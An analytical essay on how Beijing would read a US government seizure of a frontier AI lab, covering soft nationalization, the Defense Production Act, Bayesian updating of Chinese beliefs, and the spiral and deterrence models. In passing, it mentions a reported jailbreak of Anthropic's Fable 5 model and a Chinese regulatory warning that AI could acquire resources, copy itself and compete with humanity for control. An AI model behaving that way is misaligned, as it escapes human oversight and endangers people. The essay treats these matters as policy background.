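# How rival states would read a government seizure of a leading AI lab

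## What a government seizure would be, and why a rival's reading matters

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. The United States has only a few: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and, on some counts, xAI. A government seizes such a lab when it takes the right to make decisions about the lab's models, computers or staff without the lab's free consent, whether or not it also takes ownership. The United States has not nationalized any frontier lab, but since 2024 researchers, former lab employees and an official commission have debated whether the government should, or inevitably will, take control of the most advanced AI work. Much of that debate is about how China would respond.

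The labs are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some analysts expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to follow soon after. They think the first state to have it could dominate the others. Chinese leaders who took that possibility seriously would have to decide whether an American seizure was an attempt to stop something dangerous or the start of a military race.

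How a rival reads the seizure could decide whether it works. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* estimates that American labs led Chinese labs by about seven months in early 2026. If Washington took over the leading lab and halted its work for six months on safety grounds, about a month of that lead would remain, provided Chinese labs kept to their earlier pace. If Beijing responded with a crash program, a state effort that gives one technical goal priority for money, people and materials, the lead could vanish before the halt ended. American officials would then face strong pressure to resume early, and a seizure meant to slow AI development could speed it up.

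### What a frontier lab holds

Some of a lab's assets are easy for a government to take. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. Compute, the specialized chips and data centers used to train and run models, is in known places, so a government can guard it or reassign it.

Staff and know-how are harder to seize. jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, says the work has no settled recipe and that results depend on luck, judgment under time pressure and the expertise of a handful of researchers. Those researchers can move freely between companies because California does not enforce non-compete agreements, and many are already rich enough to quit. In the essay's imagined case, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals to do certain military work. The company complies, but takes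 twice as long as usual. Senior researchers leave, investors lower the company's valuation because of political risk, and the government supports it in exchange for board seats and more classified work. Washington ends up in control of a lab that has fallen behind its competitors. The weights also lose value quickly in this account, because a model that leads today is no longer at the frontier within a quarter.

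This is one insider's thought experiment, and a government that seized several labs at once, or won over their staff, might do better. A rival would judge a seizure partly by what it expected the seizure to yield, so Chinese officials who shared jhallard's view might see an American mistake and a chance to catch up without needing a crash program of their own.

### The range of state control

Soft nationalization is growing state control over a private lab through contracts, testing, security rules and orders, short of ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) predicts a sequence for the United States. The first stage is visibility, in which officials use mandatory reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters to learn what the labs are building. The second is conditional permission, in which the government gains a say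 over risky deployments, who may use a model and the release of weights. The labs then take on classified development work in secure facilities, and the state sets priorities for their chips and electricity. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if all this fails, or in a crisis.

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, could give the government considerable control over AI companies without any change of ownership. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the president can compel companies to accept contracts that serve national defense, and can control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to it. By claiming the necessary computing power for a government project, the president could in effect ban frontier training runs everywhere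 else. Hastings-Woodhouse cautions that although a literal reading of the law seems to allow this, its feasibility is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Such an order would be a seizure even if no shares changed hands, because the labs would no longer decide what to train. A government purchase of shares that a lab freely accepted would not be a seizure. Many likely cases fall in between, where a lab agrees to terms because it expects worse if it refuses, and an outside observer would struggle to say when the government took over.

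By mid-2026 the United States had moved partway along this range. A 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of very large models report their training plans and safety-test results, but the government reversed it in January 2025. In June 2026 a new order rejected licensing and created a voluntary 30-day pathway for labs to give federal agencies access to models before release. The government also applied harder pressure that year, including a Pentagon threat to use that Act against Anthropic and a temporary restriction on the company's Fable 5 model. On June 5, President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). According to the Cairo Review, soft nationalization had begun but formal nationalization was not close.

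### Safety and racing as motives

The Cairo Review also lists events that could push Washington further, for different reasons. If officials learned too late of a large training run they could not evaluate, they might take over the lab to find out what it had built and to contain it. That would be a safety-motivated seizure, meant to slow, stop or contain dangerous AI development. A seizure after a Chinese breakthrough would more likely be race-motivated, meant to reach powerful AI before a rival does. A model able to break into critical computer systems could prompt either kind of seizure.

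In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the program's stated purpose, "racing to and acquiring" the technology. The Commission cannot commit the government to anything, but a Chinese analyst trying to interpret a later seizure could point to a public document in which an official American body proposed a state AGI program with the aim of racing.

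The two motives are hard to separate because the same measures serve both. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In one chapter, *The Project*, he argues that only the government can protect model weights from Chinese espionage. Better protection would both keep a dangerous model away from careless users and preserve the American lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar case for security and calls it almost certain that the Chinese Communist Party has penetrated every American frontier lab. Merging the labs also serves both motives, because it removes the pressure on them to outrun one another and combines their chips and researchers in a single, stronger project.

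Aschenbrenner goes further and treats the lead itself as a safety measure. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the series, he argues that a country two years ahead could spend months checking that its systems were under control, while a country two months ahead could spare no time. On this view, the government must race now so that it can be careful later. The argument is coherent, but a rival has little reason to find it reassuring, because the rival would see the racing first and have to take the later caution on trust. Even Hastings-Woodhouse, whose plan is written around safety and proposes pause rules and an oversight board with the legal power to block new training runs, still expects that the ultimate goal of any government project would be to reach AGI before America's adversaries.

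### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. A state that fortifies its border may want only to be left alone, but its neighbor cannot be sure of this and arms in turn. Both can end up poorer and in more danger even though both would have preferred restraint. A seized lab would present the same difficulty, because guarded data centers, vetted researchers and close ties to the intelligence agencies would look much the same from Beijing whether Washington meant to contain a model or to build a stronger one. Rendall and colleagues think the idea that superintelligence could let one state take over the world is enough to risk an intense security dilemma, because misplaced trust might be impossible to correct. The concept is less useful if the American government does seize a lab to gain dominance over China,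 because Chinese alarm would then be accurate and a clearer explanation from Washington would not remove it.

### From a seizure to a response

The prediction that a seizure would set off a rival crash program can fail at any of several steps. The rival has to see the seizure, infer a motive for it, decide that a response is worthwhile and be able to carry one out. It also has to choose to match the American program rather than steal from it, sabotage it or bargain over it.

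A takeover by contract and quiet pressure might give the rival no clear event to react to. If Beijing already regarded American labs as arms of the state, it would learn little from a formal seizure. It could also misread the motive in either direction. Its leaders might conclude from the seizure that Washington was racing and still do nothing, since Rendall and colleagues observe that policymakers in general are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction if they have no direct experience of it. A government that did want to match the American project might lack the chips, but it could still attempt theft or sabotage, which require different resources from training a model.

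Suppose, for illustration, that the rival has an 80 percent chance of passing each of four steps: seeing the act, reading it as racing, deciding to respond and being able to. If the steps are independent, the chance of passing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. That figure covers every kind of hostile response, of which a crash program is only one. The steps are probably linked, because a government that expects the worst from Washington will watch more closely and decide faster, which raises the total. Only the difference a seizure makes counts against it. If China would have launched a crash program anyway, the seizure did not cause it, even if the program came a month after the seizure.

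### The dispute since 2024

The current argument began with *Situational Awareness*, in which Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to literal nationalization. The leading labs would agree to merge, "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and the core research team would move to a secure site. He presented this mainly as a forecast.

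Aschenbrenner's critics raised different objections. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the assumption that AGI was imminent. If it was not, neither government would have the same reason to hurry. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compared AGI to a general input that thousands of producers combine with their own tools. It argued that most military technology already works this way, and that a state can keep its weapons secret without controlling the whole industry behind them. The objection most relevant to rivals came from *Against Aschenbrenner*, which argued that his account made the dangerous world it described more likely by presenting AI as a national security contest.

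Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, published in December 2024, centers on how China would react. The research note argues that a larger lead gives the United States less reason to race, so pooling all Western compute in one project could reduce racing by extending that lead. It also describes effects that could offset this. China might centralize too, and might do it more efficiently. It might try harder to steal the weights, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could slow the project from within. And if Washington had justified centralization by the need to beat China, pausing at the critical moment would become politically harder.

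Forethought calls the net effect on racing unclear. Its best guess is that centralization would probably intensify racing by prompting China to speed up, unless China lacked the compute to compete or the American merger went surprisingly well. In the main text, Forethought argues from incentives and gives no historical case of a rival behaving this way, so the argument is better evidence that the effect is plausible than that it is strong.

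Forethought's best guess is a version of the view that a seizure would provoke a race. Rendall and colleagues hold a similar view. In October 2026, they found that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urged the United States to avoid provoking it. If they are right, a race can still be prevented, and an American seizure could do real damage by provoking one.

Others think the race has already started, or will start regardless, so a seizure would add little. *Situational Awareness* takes this view and tells readers to assume a full Chinese AGI effort. In that account, Beijing wakes up when it sees jumps in capability, soaring AI revenue and enormous data centers. The essay also lists Chinese mobilization among the things that might push Washington to act, which is the reverse of the cause and effect in the provocation argument. The finding by Rendall and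 colleagues counts against the claim that China is already racing, but it does not show what China would do once AGI looked close.

Some argue, more hopefully, that central control would make a deal with the rival easier. A government in charge of its country's frontier work could halt it, open it to inspection or negotiate limits on it, while no single company can make those promises for its competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralize, recommends that any government project keep a team working on ways to verify an international agreement and prepare early for diplomacy with adversaries. Aschenbrenner also wants a deal, but only once it is clear that the United States will win. Washington would then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. He considers a treaty between closely matched rivals unstable, since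 either could break away and gain a decisive advantage within months. His plan depends on China neither catching up nor lashing out in the meantime.

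## What Beijing already assumes about American AI labs

How strongly a seizure would affect Chinese leaders depends on what they already believed. Two beliefs matter, and an official could hold either without the other. The first is that Washington uses its AI labs against China. The second is that Washington thinks AGI is near and that the first state to build it could dominate the rest. An official who held only the first belief would see the labs as one more tool of a hostile power and would have no special reason to hurry toward AGI. An official who also held the second would think that this power expected to win outright within a few years.

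If Beijing already assumes that Washington is hostile, it would learn little new about that hostility from a seizure. But it could still learn what Washington expects from AGI, and so what AGI might be worth to China.

### Why Chinese analysts tie the labs to the state

Chinese suspicion of American AI policy is older than the debate about seizure. In October 2022 Washington began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it later tightened the rules several times. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the labs became part of this effort. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic urged the White House science office to keep strict chip controls on countries such as China. A Chinese official could therefore see the leading labs as participants in containment even without considering their military work.

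The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 added to this. Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified government systems but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier vetoing lawful uses. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts concluded from the dispute that once AI becomes strategically central, Washington will not let a company's values or safety commitments stand in its way. They drew the same conclusion from the presence of Anthropic engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. An outside observer could instead take the dispute as evidence against belief A, because a lab that refuses its own military is not simply an arm of the state.

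In June 2026, press reports said the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can automatically find security flaws in software, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If the reports are accurate, belief A is true in at least one case. A September Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint says Beijing was alarmed by the release of Mythos and pushed Chinese companies to match it. The Chinese lab Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, announced in August that it had done so. This is some of the firmest evidence about Chinese reactions because it concerns what officials did. They responded to a private company's new capability even though the US had not seized any lab.

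Also in June, the government temporarily restricted Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, but gave Anthropic no specifics. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The government presented the restriction as a safety measure, and it is the closest thing so far to a small safety-motivated seizure. The Cairo Review nevertheless predicts that Beijing will see it as further proof that labs, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and the White House belong to one national-security system. This is an outside analyst's forecast, and it cites no Chinese official or scholar who holds that view. If it is right, the official safety explanation did little to reassure Beijing, the audience the government would most need to convince if it later seized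 a lab.

Proposals for government equity stakes in the labs are weaker evidence for A. Washington had already bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel, so a Chinese reader could take President Trump's June remarks as familiar industrial policy. The Cairo Review describes them as a sign that Washington increasingly treats the labs as strategic infrastructure. It does not list them among the moves that make frontier AI look to China like an American weapons project. Those moves include a former NSA director joining OpenAI's board, the use of the Defense Production Act in 2023 and lab chiefs' comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons.

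Officials have made such comparisons too. The congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program," and the historian Adam Tooze wrote in October 2026 that the Trump White House had directly linked the Manhattan Project to its Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to speed up scientific research with AI. His column for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"), rejects the analogy as a sanitized picture of a technology that grew out of search engines and advertising. Tooze teaches in New York and does not speak for China, but his column brought the White House's comparison to Chinese readers. The Cairo Review warns that anyone who assumes the labs and the government are intertwined may take even a private executive's nuclear analogy as a signal of state intent.

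The most direct Chinese statement on A comes from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. In a magazine article published on September 13, 2026, he listed six risks from AI: political subversion, cyberattack, espionage, technological monopoly, disruption of social governance and a transformation of warfare. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary of the article on the finance site JRJ, shows that he tied these risks closely to the United States. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in which attackers find flaws on an industrial scale and AI fights AI. He accused unnamed countries of invoking national security to restrict technology and build closed systems. He also cited military AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

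World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* describes the Chinese state security minister's article as the highest-level and most detailed account Beijing had given of AI's security risks. The newspaper also cites Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, who thinks Beijing sees foreign models as a direct threat and treats AI safety as a contest between adversaries.

Belief A has a weak form, that Washington uses AI policy to hold China back, and a strong form, that the labs themselves are weapons against China. Chinese officials and scholars often state the weak form openly. Xin Qiang, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, gave a typical version to the state-run Global Times in Chen Qingrui (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. He complained that containing China was crowding out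 safety in American policy and warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages. Chen Yixin came closer to the strong form by naming particular American models.

### Soft nationalization seen from the other side

A June 2026 Cairo Review essay argues that the biggest danger is each side mistaking the other's soft nationalization for militarization. Both governments are bringing their labs closer to manage a technology that is at once a commercial platform, a scientific tool, a source of cyber and biological risk and a military aid. American analysts then describe Chinese labs as nationalized in all but name, while Chinese analysts describe American labs as parts of the security state, and the result is a security dilemma. The essay grants that both readings may be accurate as far as they go, but argues that they leave out the problem the two systems share.

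American arguments about AI safety can deepen Beijing's suspicion of the labs. Anthropic has claimed both that advanced AI needs strong safety governance and that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. The more dangerous AI is, the stronger the case for denying it to China, and the more reason China has to treat the labs as part of a national-security project. The Cairo Review concludes that if every serious forum on AI governance excludes China, Beijing will have stronger incentives to regard American safety rules as disguised containment.

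The argument explains how belief A could harden even if American officials had mixed or defensive motives. But the essay quotes no Chinese text for the readings it reports, so the argument is less well documented than it might appear. Xin's complaint and Chen Yixin's article are Chinese sources that fit it, but they come from an official newspaper and a serving minister. Both would have reasons to say such things whether or not Chinese leaders privately believed them.

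### Whether Beijing thinks Washington believes in AGI

Belief B is about what Americans believe, so a Chinese official could hold it while thinking the Americans were deluded. The political economist Di Dongsheng seems close to that position. His essay *China's AI Strategy*, translated for the newsletter Sinification, describes the American pursuit of AI as something like a quest for divine enlightenment. In his account, Americans seek "the singularity," the moment when machines surpass human abilities, and fear that China might reach it first. Di thinks China is wiser to build specialized systems with practical uses, and he expects the American AI bubble to burst. He would learn little new about American beliefs from a seizure.

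Similar descriptions have appeared in official media. In February 2026 the People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In it, the paper's commentator Peng Fei said that some developed countries were pursuing superintelligence at full speed. He did not name the United States, though few other countries fit the description. Zeng warned against letting AI development become an arms race and preferred a slightly slower pace with firmer safety. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) presents the interview in English.

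By September the American statements were reaching Chinese readers more directly. Chen Qingrui's article quoted Trump's view that whoever wins the AI race "wins." *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translated another Global Times report, about three Anthropic researchers who feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Anyone in Beijing who follows American AI policy has therefore heard that some Americans consider AGI close and decisive.

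Beijing would find it harder to tell whether the American government believes AGI is near and will be decisive, because American policy has supported both readings. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* traces the chip rules of 2023 and January 2025 to the idea that superintelligence was only a few years off and that American chips were the way to reach it. The Trump administration repealed the January 2025 rule in May 2025. A government sure that AGI was imminent and decisive would have little reason to ease a rival's access to the chips. Brookings argued for looser controls partly on the grounds that AI progress had hit a wall, a claim that newer models have since made outdated. Beijing could still have taken the loosening as a sign of American doubt.

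Other American documents are just as mixed. The June 2026 executive order on pre-release access treats frontier AI mainly as a matter of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, but it also calls for "global AI dominance." A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review reads that phrase as early contingency planning rather than immediate policy. A seizure under a law with that wording would come close to an official declaration of belief B.

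Chinese officials can also discount American talk because the speakers may profit from it. When American lab leaders called for a slowdown in September, Mint noted that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as fearmongering. *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds another reason for doubt, judging in 2025 that officials in Beijing knew the argument about decisive advantage but had probably not worked out its full implications. That is an informed guess about private thinking, made before Mythos, and should carry modest weight.

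### What Chinese leaders and engineers think of AGI

Washington's opinion of AGI would influence Chinese leaders more if they already partly shared it. Xi Jinping's public remarks leave unclear whether he does. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, he asked how people should live with machines once the machines begin to think. People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026) was still quoting that line in November. According to Mint, he also insisted that AI stay under human control, then called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept." That call was a veiled criticism of American chip controls. Xi has described AI as decisive for China's ability to compete globally, but an official could say the same about an ordinary industrial technology.

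Chen Yixin is similarly ambitious about AI in his article. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and wants China to use its ability to mobilize resources nationwide. So a Chinese official was using the language of national mobilization though no American seizure had occurred. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, Chen also wants more work on chips and other core technologies, and closer study of where AI is heading. Yet none of his six risks is that AI escapes human control, or that one state reaches AGI first and gains an advantage no one can answer. He wrote at length about what foreign powers could do to China with AI roughly as it exists.

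Chinese regulators have gone further on the first of those dangers. The 2025 version of the cyberspace regulator's safety framework warned that sudden leaps in intelligence could lead AI to acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A July commentary in the same journal, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool") (Wen, 2026), had called AI a strategic technology that was turning science fiction into reality.

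The November piece is limited evidence. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "intelligence burst." Some may read the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the piece does not call for a slowdown. It also describes a danger to everyone, so a leader who accepted it might conclude that winning the race was worth little if the winner could not control the result. A leader who believes in powerful AI could therefore see a seizure as a sensible precaution as easily as a bid for dominance.

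Engineers at Chinese labs often take talk of doom less seriously. Some told the Wall Street Journal that they still trailed American labs by months or more and that an existential threat seemed distant. The newspaper wrote that the people building and regulating China's leading models do not think they have yet built this century's nuclear weapon. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab said this is partly because American labs are progressing faster and are closer to the frontier, so their staff may see more dangerous things. If Chinese engineers agree with her, they have reason to treat a US government seizure of a lab as a clue to results they have not seen.

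The Chinese companies are more ambitious than the engineers' doubts might suggest. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap on self-improving AI. Z.AI's co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July that the company would spend two years on such systems and also invest heavily in safety. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but do not yet think in terms of superintelligence.

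*The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, ChinaTalk's partial translation of a January 2026 summit in Beijing, includes remarks by Yao Shunyu, a principal AI researcher at Tencent who used to work at OpenAI. He said that many Chinese researchers rush to attempt something once another group has proved it possible, but are slower to take risks on unproven methods. A seizure might suggest to Chinese labs and their funders that a working method existed, even though it would not reveal the method.

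### How little the public record shows about private belief

All of these speakers have reasons for speaking that are unrelated to their private beliefs. Xi's words set the line for every official below him, but he could have given his July speech whether he expected AGI in two years or in forty. Chen Yixin leads an agency whose importance grows with foreign threats, and he published his article eleven days before the date then expected for a summit between Xi and Trump. Gao thought the article set red lines for the AI talks that would precede the summit. The Global Times quotes experts who support official criticisms of the United States, so it is better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what Chinese leaders think.

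Scholars have more freedom to disagree. Di regards the pursuit of the singularity as an expensive faith, while Zeng treats superintelligence as a real prospect that requires new ways of making it safe. Their disagreement suggests that Chinese experts have no single view, and neither text shows that Xi or his colleagues agree with either scholar. Company leaders need to attract investors and researchers, which encourages them to talk boldly about AGI.

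Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than any of these statements. Beijing's push to match Mythos diverted companies' effort from other work, which supports the view that officials feared American cyber capabilities. It does not show that they expected AGI, since a government worried only about hackers would have acted the same way.

### How far a seizure would move each belief

Bayes' rule describes how an observer should revise a belief when new evidence arrives. The prior is how probable the observer thought the belief was beforehand. In odds form, the rule is a single multiplication:

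odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true, divided by its probability if the belief is false. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody outside Beijing knows the real ones.

Suppose Chinese leaders are 90 percent sure that Washington uses its labs against China, which is odds of 9 to 1. If a seizure is twice as likely when that belief is true as when it is false, seeing one raises the odds to 18 to 1, or about 95 percent. Suppose they also see only a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that Washington thinks AGI is near and decisive. If a seizure is four times as likely when that belief is true, the odds rise to 4 to 4, or 50 percent. The seizure raises their confidence in the first belief by about 5 percentage points and in the second by 30.

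Beijing could hold a prior of 90 percent on A without any special hostility. An observer who began at even odds and then saw four independent events, each 1.7 times as likely if A were true than if it were false, would reach odds of 1.7⁴, or about 8.4 to 1, which is a probability of 89 percent. The chip controls, the Pentagon dispute, the reported use of Mythos and the Fable 5 restriction could be four such events. They are not fully independent, so the calculation gives them somewhat too much weight.

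Hostility toward China has the smaller of the two likelihood ratios because it makes a seizure only somewhat more likely. A hostile government can already get much of what it wants from the labs by contract, and a government with no hostile intent might also seize a lab to contain a dangerous model. Belief in AGI raises the likelihood of a seizure more. According to the Cairo Review, a direct takeover would raise difficult questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law. An administration that regarded AI as an ordinary technology would have little reason to take on those problems.

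Changing the assumptions shows which of them matter:

| Case | Prior | Likelihood ratio | After the seizure | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief A | 90% | 2 | 95% | 5 |
| Belief B | 20% | 4 | 50% | 30 |
| Belief B, with the same ratio as A | 20% | 2 | 33% | 13 |
| Belief B, if Beijing already leans toward it | 60% | 4 | 86% | 26 |
| Belief B, if Beijing is already fairly sure | 80% | 4 | 94% | 14 |
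| Belief B, if the seizure has an ordinary explanation | 20% | 1.2 | 23% | 3 |

Even with the same likelihood ratio, B moves more than A, because A is already close to certainty and has little room to rise. B would still move more if its prior were much higher than 20 percent. That matters because, given Di's essay and the state media reports, 20 percent looks low for Chinese specialists, though it may not be low for the leaders they advise.

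The last row most weakens the idea that Beijing would learn something new about AGI from a seizure. Washington might take over a lab for reasons unrelated to AGI, such as a cyber emergency like the one officials alleged over Fable 5, a quarrel with a military supplier or a wish to share in the profits. Beijing would learn almost nothing about AGI if the government bought shares in a lab, as it did with Intel. But an order that moved the best researchers to a secure site and gave them most of the country's AI chips would be hard to explain by anything other than AGI.

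The two beliefs are most alarming together. If they are independent, the chance that Washington is both hostile and convinced of AGI rises from 18 percent (0.9 × 0.2) to about 47 percent (0.95 × 0.5). Nearly all of the increase comes from the belief about AGI, since revising only the belief about hostility would raise the chance to 19 percent.

Beijing would still have to decide whether Washington was right. Suppose Chinese leaders respect American judgment and would put the chance of near and decisive AGI at 50 percent if Washington believed in it and 10 percent if Washington did not. When B rises from 20 to 50 percent, their own estimate rises from 18 to 30 percent. Leaders who shared Di's view of the American quest might use 12 and 10 percent instead. Their estimate would rise only from about 10 to 11 percent, and they could see no need for their own AGI program even after Washington seized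 a lab.

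## Two theories of how rivals respond: the spiral model and the deterrence model

Once Chinese leaders had revised their view of Washington, they would have to decide how to respond. Political scientists have two standard accounts of how governments react when a rival shows strength, with opposite predictions. Robert Jervis set out both in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the spiral model, pressure on a fearful rival produces counter-pressure and a race that neither side wanted. In the deterrence model, weakness encourages an ambitious rival and firmness restrains it.

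Forethought's best guess is that centralizing the Western labs would lead China to speed up, which follows the spiral model. Aschenbrenner's advice to secure a lead first and offer China a deal afterwards is closer to the deterrence model.

### What each model assumes about the rival

The two models have much in common, according to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout that outlines Jervis's chapter. Both try to explain why wars break out, and both put much of the blame on misperception. In each, a government chooses a harmful policy because it wrongly expects the other side to comply. In the spiral model, it threatens a rival it should have reassured, and the rival responds by arming itself. In the deterrence model, it makes concessions to a rival it should have threatened, and the rival demands more.

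The models differ over what the rival wants. The spiral model assumes a security seeker, a state that would prefer mutual restraint to winning a race if it could trust the other side. Such a state arms because it is afraid, so threats make it arm further. The deterrence model assumes a state that wants to gain at others' expense and will do so when it expects to lose little. Threats may persuade such a state that it would lose too much.

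The spiral model rests on the security dilemma. In a passage that NonZero Newsletter quotes, Jervis wrote that states seeking to defend themselves "get too much and too little" because they gain the means to attack but end up with less security than they hoped for.

A spiral can start even if neither side misjudges the other. A government may correctly believe that its rival is peaceful today and still worry about the rival's next leader. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts fueled by misperception and treat other conflicts as tragic results of competition for security. If Washington seized a lab for safety reasons and Beijing mistook the seizure for a bid for dominance, a better explanation from Washington might help. It would help much less if Beijing believed the explanation but feared what a later president would do with the lab.

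The spiral model predicts that Chinese leaders would notice the seized lab's guarded data centers and merged research teams, fear falling permanently behind, and direct more money and chips to their own labs. American officials would then cite the Chinese effort as proof that China had been racing all along, and would cut short any pause they had planned. The deterrence model predicts that Chinese leaders would conclude they could not win without giving up more than they were willing to, and would slow down or bargain. On that view, the United States would take the greater risk by leaving its labs divided and easy to steal from, because Chinese leaders would then think they could win.

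The deterrence model fits a military threat better than it fits a seizure. A deterrent threat is conditional, so the rival can avoid punishment by holding back. A seizure alone sets no condition, because the American lab would keep getting stronger whether or not China showed restraint. The lab would also need time to produce anything decisive, and a rival that expected to be helpless later would have a reason to act sooner. Washington could add the missing condition by offering to slow its own project if China slowed too. That offer would draw on both models by combining pressure with reassurance.

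The two models overlap when a government acts out of contempt. The MIT lecture notes describe a state that bullies a rival because it thinks the rival is too cowardly to resist. This kind of spiral develops slowly or not at all, because the bully knows it is doing harm and a firm response proves its assumption wrong. American officials who seized a lab believing China would not dare to respond could correct themselves if it did. Officials who considered the seizure purely defensive would find that harder, since they would see no reason for China to respond.

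### Why the same events can seem to confirm both

Suppose China speeds up its AI work after a seizure. An American official who believes the spiral model will conclude that the seizure provoked China. A colleague who believes the deterrence model will conclude that China was already racing and that Washington acted too late. If China does not speed up, the first official can argue that China never meant to race, and the colleague can argue that the seizure deterred it. Neither can observe what China would have done without the seizure, so each relies on prior beliefs to judge that.

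Jervis thought this was a general problem. "People perceive what they expect to be present," he wrote, as quoted in student notes on the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki. He also argued that governments don't apply the same reasoning to their own behavior as to their rivals'. An official who knows that the seizure was for safety may therefore assume that Beijing knows it too, and see any Chinese buildup as unprovoked.

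Jervis thought neither model was always right. In a thread about the book, Poast (2021) notes that Jervis needed both to explain the world wars. Historians often describe 1914 as a spiral and the 1930s as a failure of deterrence, in which concessions encouraged Hitler. According to Poast, Jervis thought the important question was why leaders believe they face one situation or the other, and whether they are right.

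Leaders under time pressure may favor deterrence whatever the facts. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Joshua Kertzer argue in *Shooting from the Hip* that intuition inclines people toward retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought inclines them toward diplomacy. They found support in an experiment that made people decide quickly, a survey of thinking styles, a text analysis of American foreign policy officials during the Cold War and a case study of Ronald Reagan. Their evidence on leaders is all American, but if Chinese leaders think the same way, a sudden seizure would produce a harsher response than a seizure Washington had discussed openly for months.

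### Whether AI favors the attacker

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, added that the dilemma's severity depends on whether offense has the advantage, meaning that attacking is easier than defending, and on whether observers can tell offensive steps from defensive ones. The dilemma is worst when offense has the advantage and the steps look alike, because a state cannot be sure what its rival intends and waiting is dangerous. It is mildest when defense has the advantage and the steps look different. In the two intermediate cases, a state may be unsure of its rival's intentions but able to protect itself, or may face a dangerous attacker but get a clear warning.

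For a seized lab, the offense condition depends on what an AI lead could do to a nuclear-armed rival. Rendall and colleagues describe worries that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a missile defense that lets nothing through. Either would remove the rival's ability to retaliate. James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect key systems from networks, and that an attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions. If he is right, China could fall far behind in AI and still be safe from invasion.

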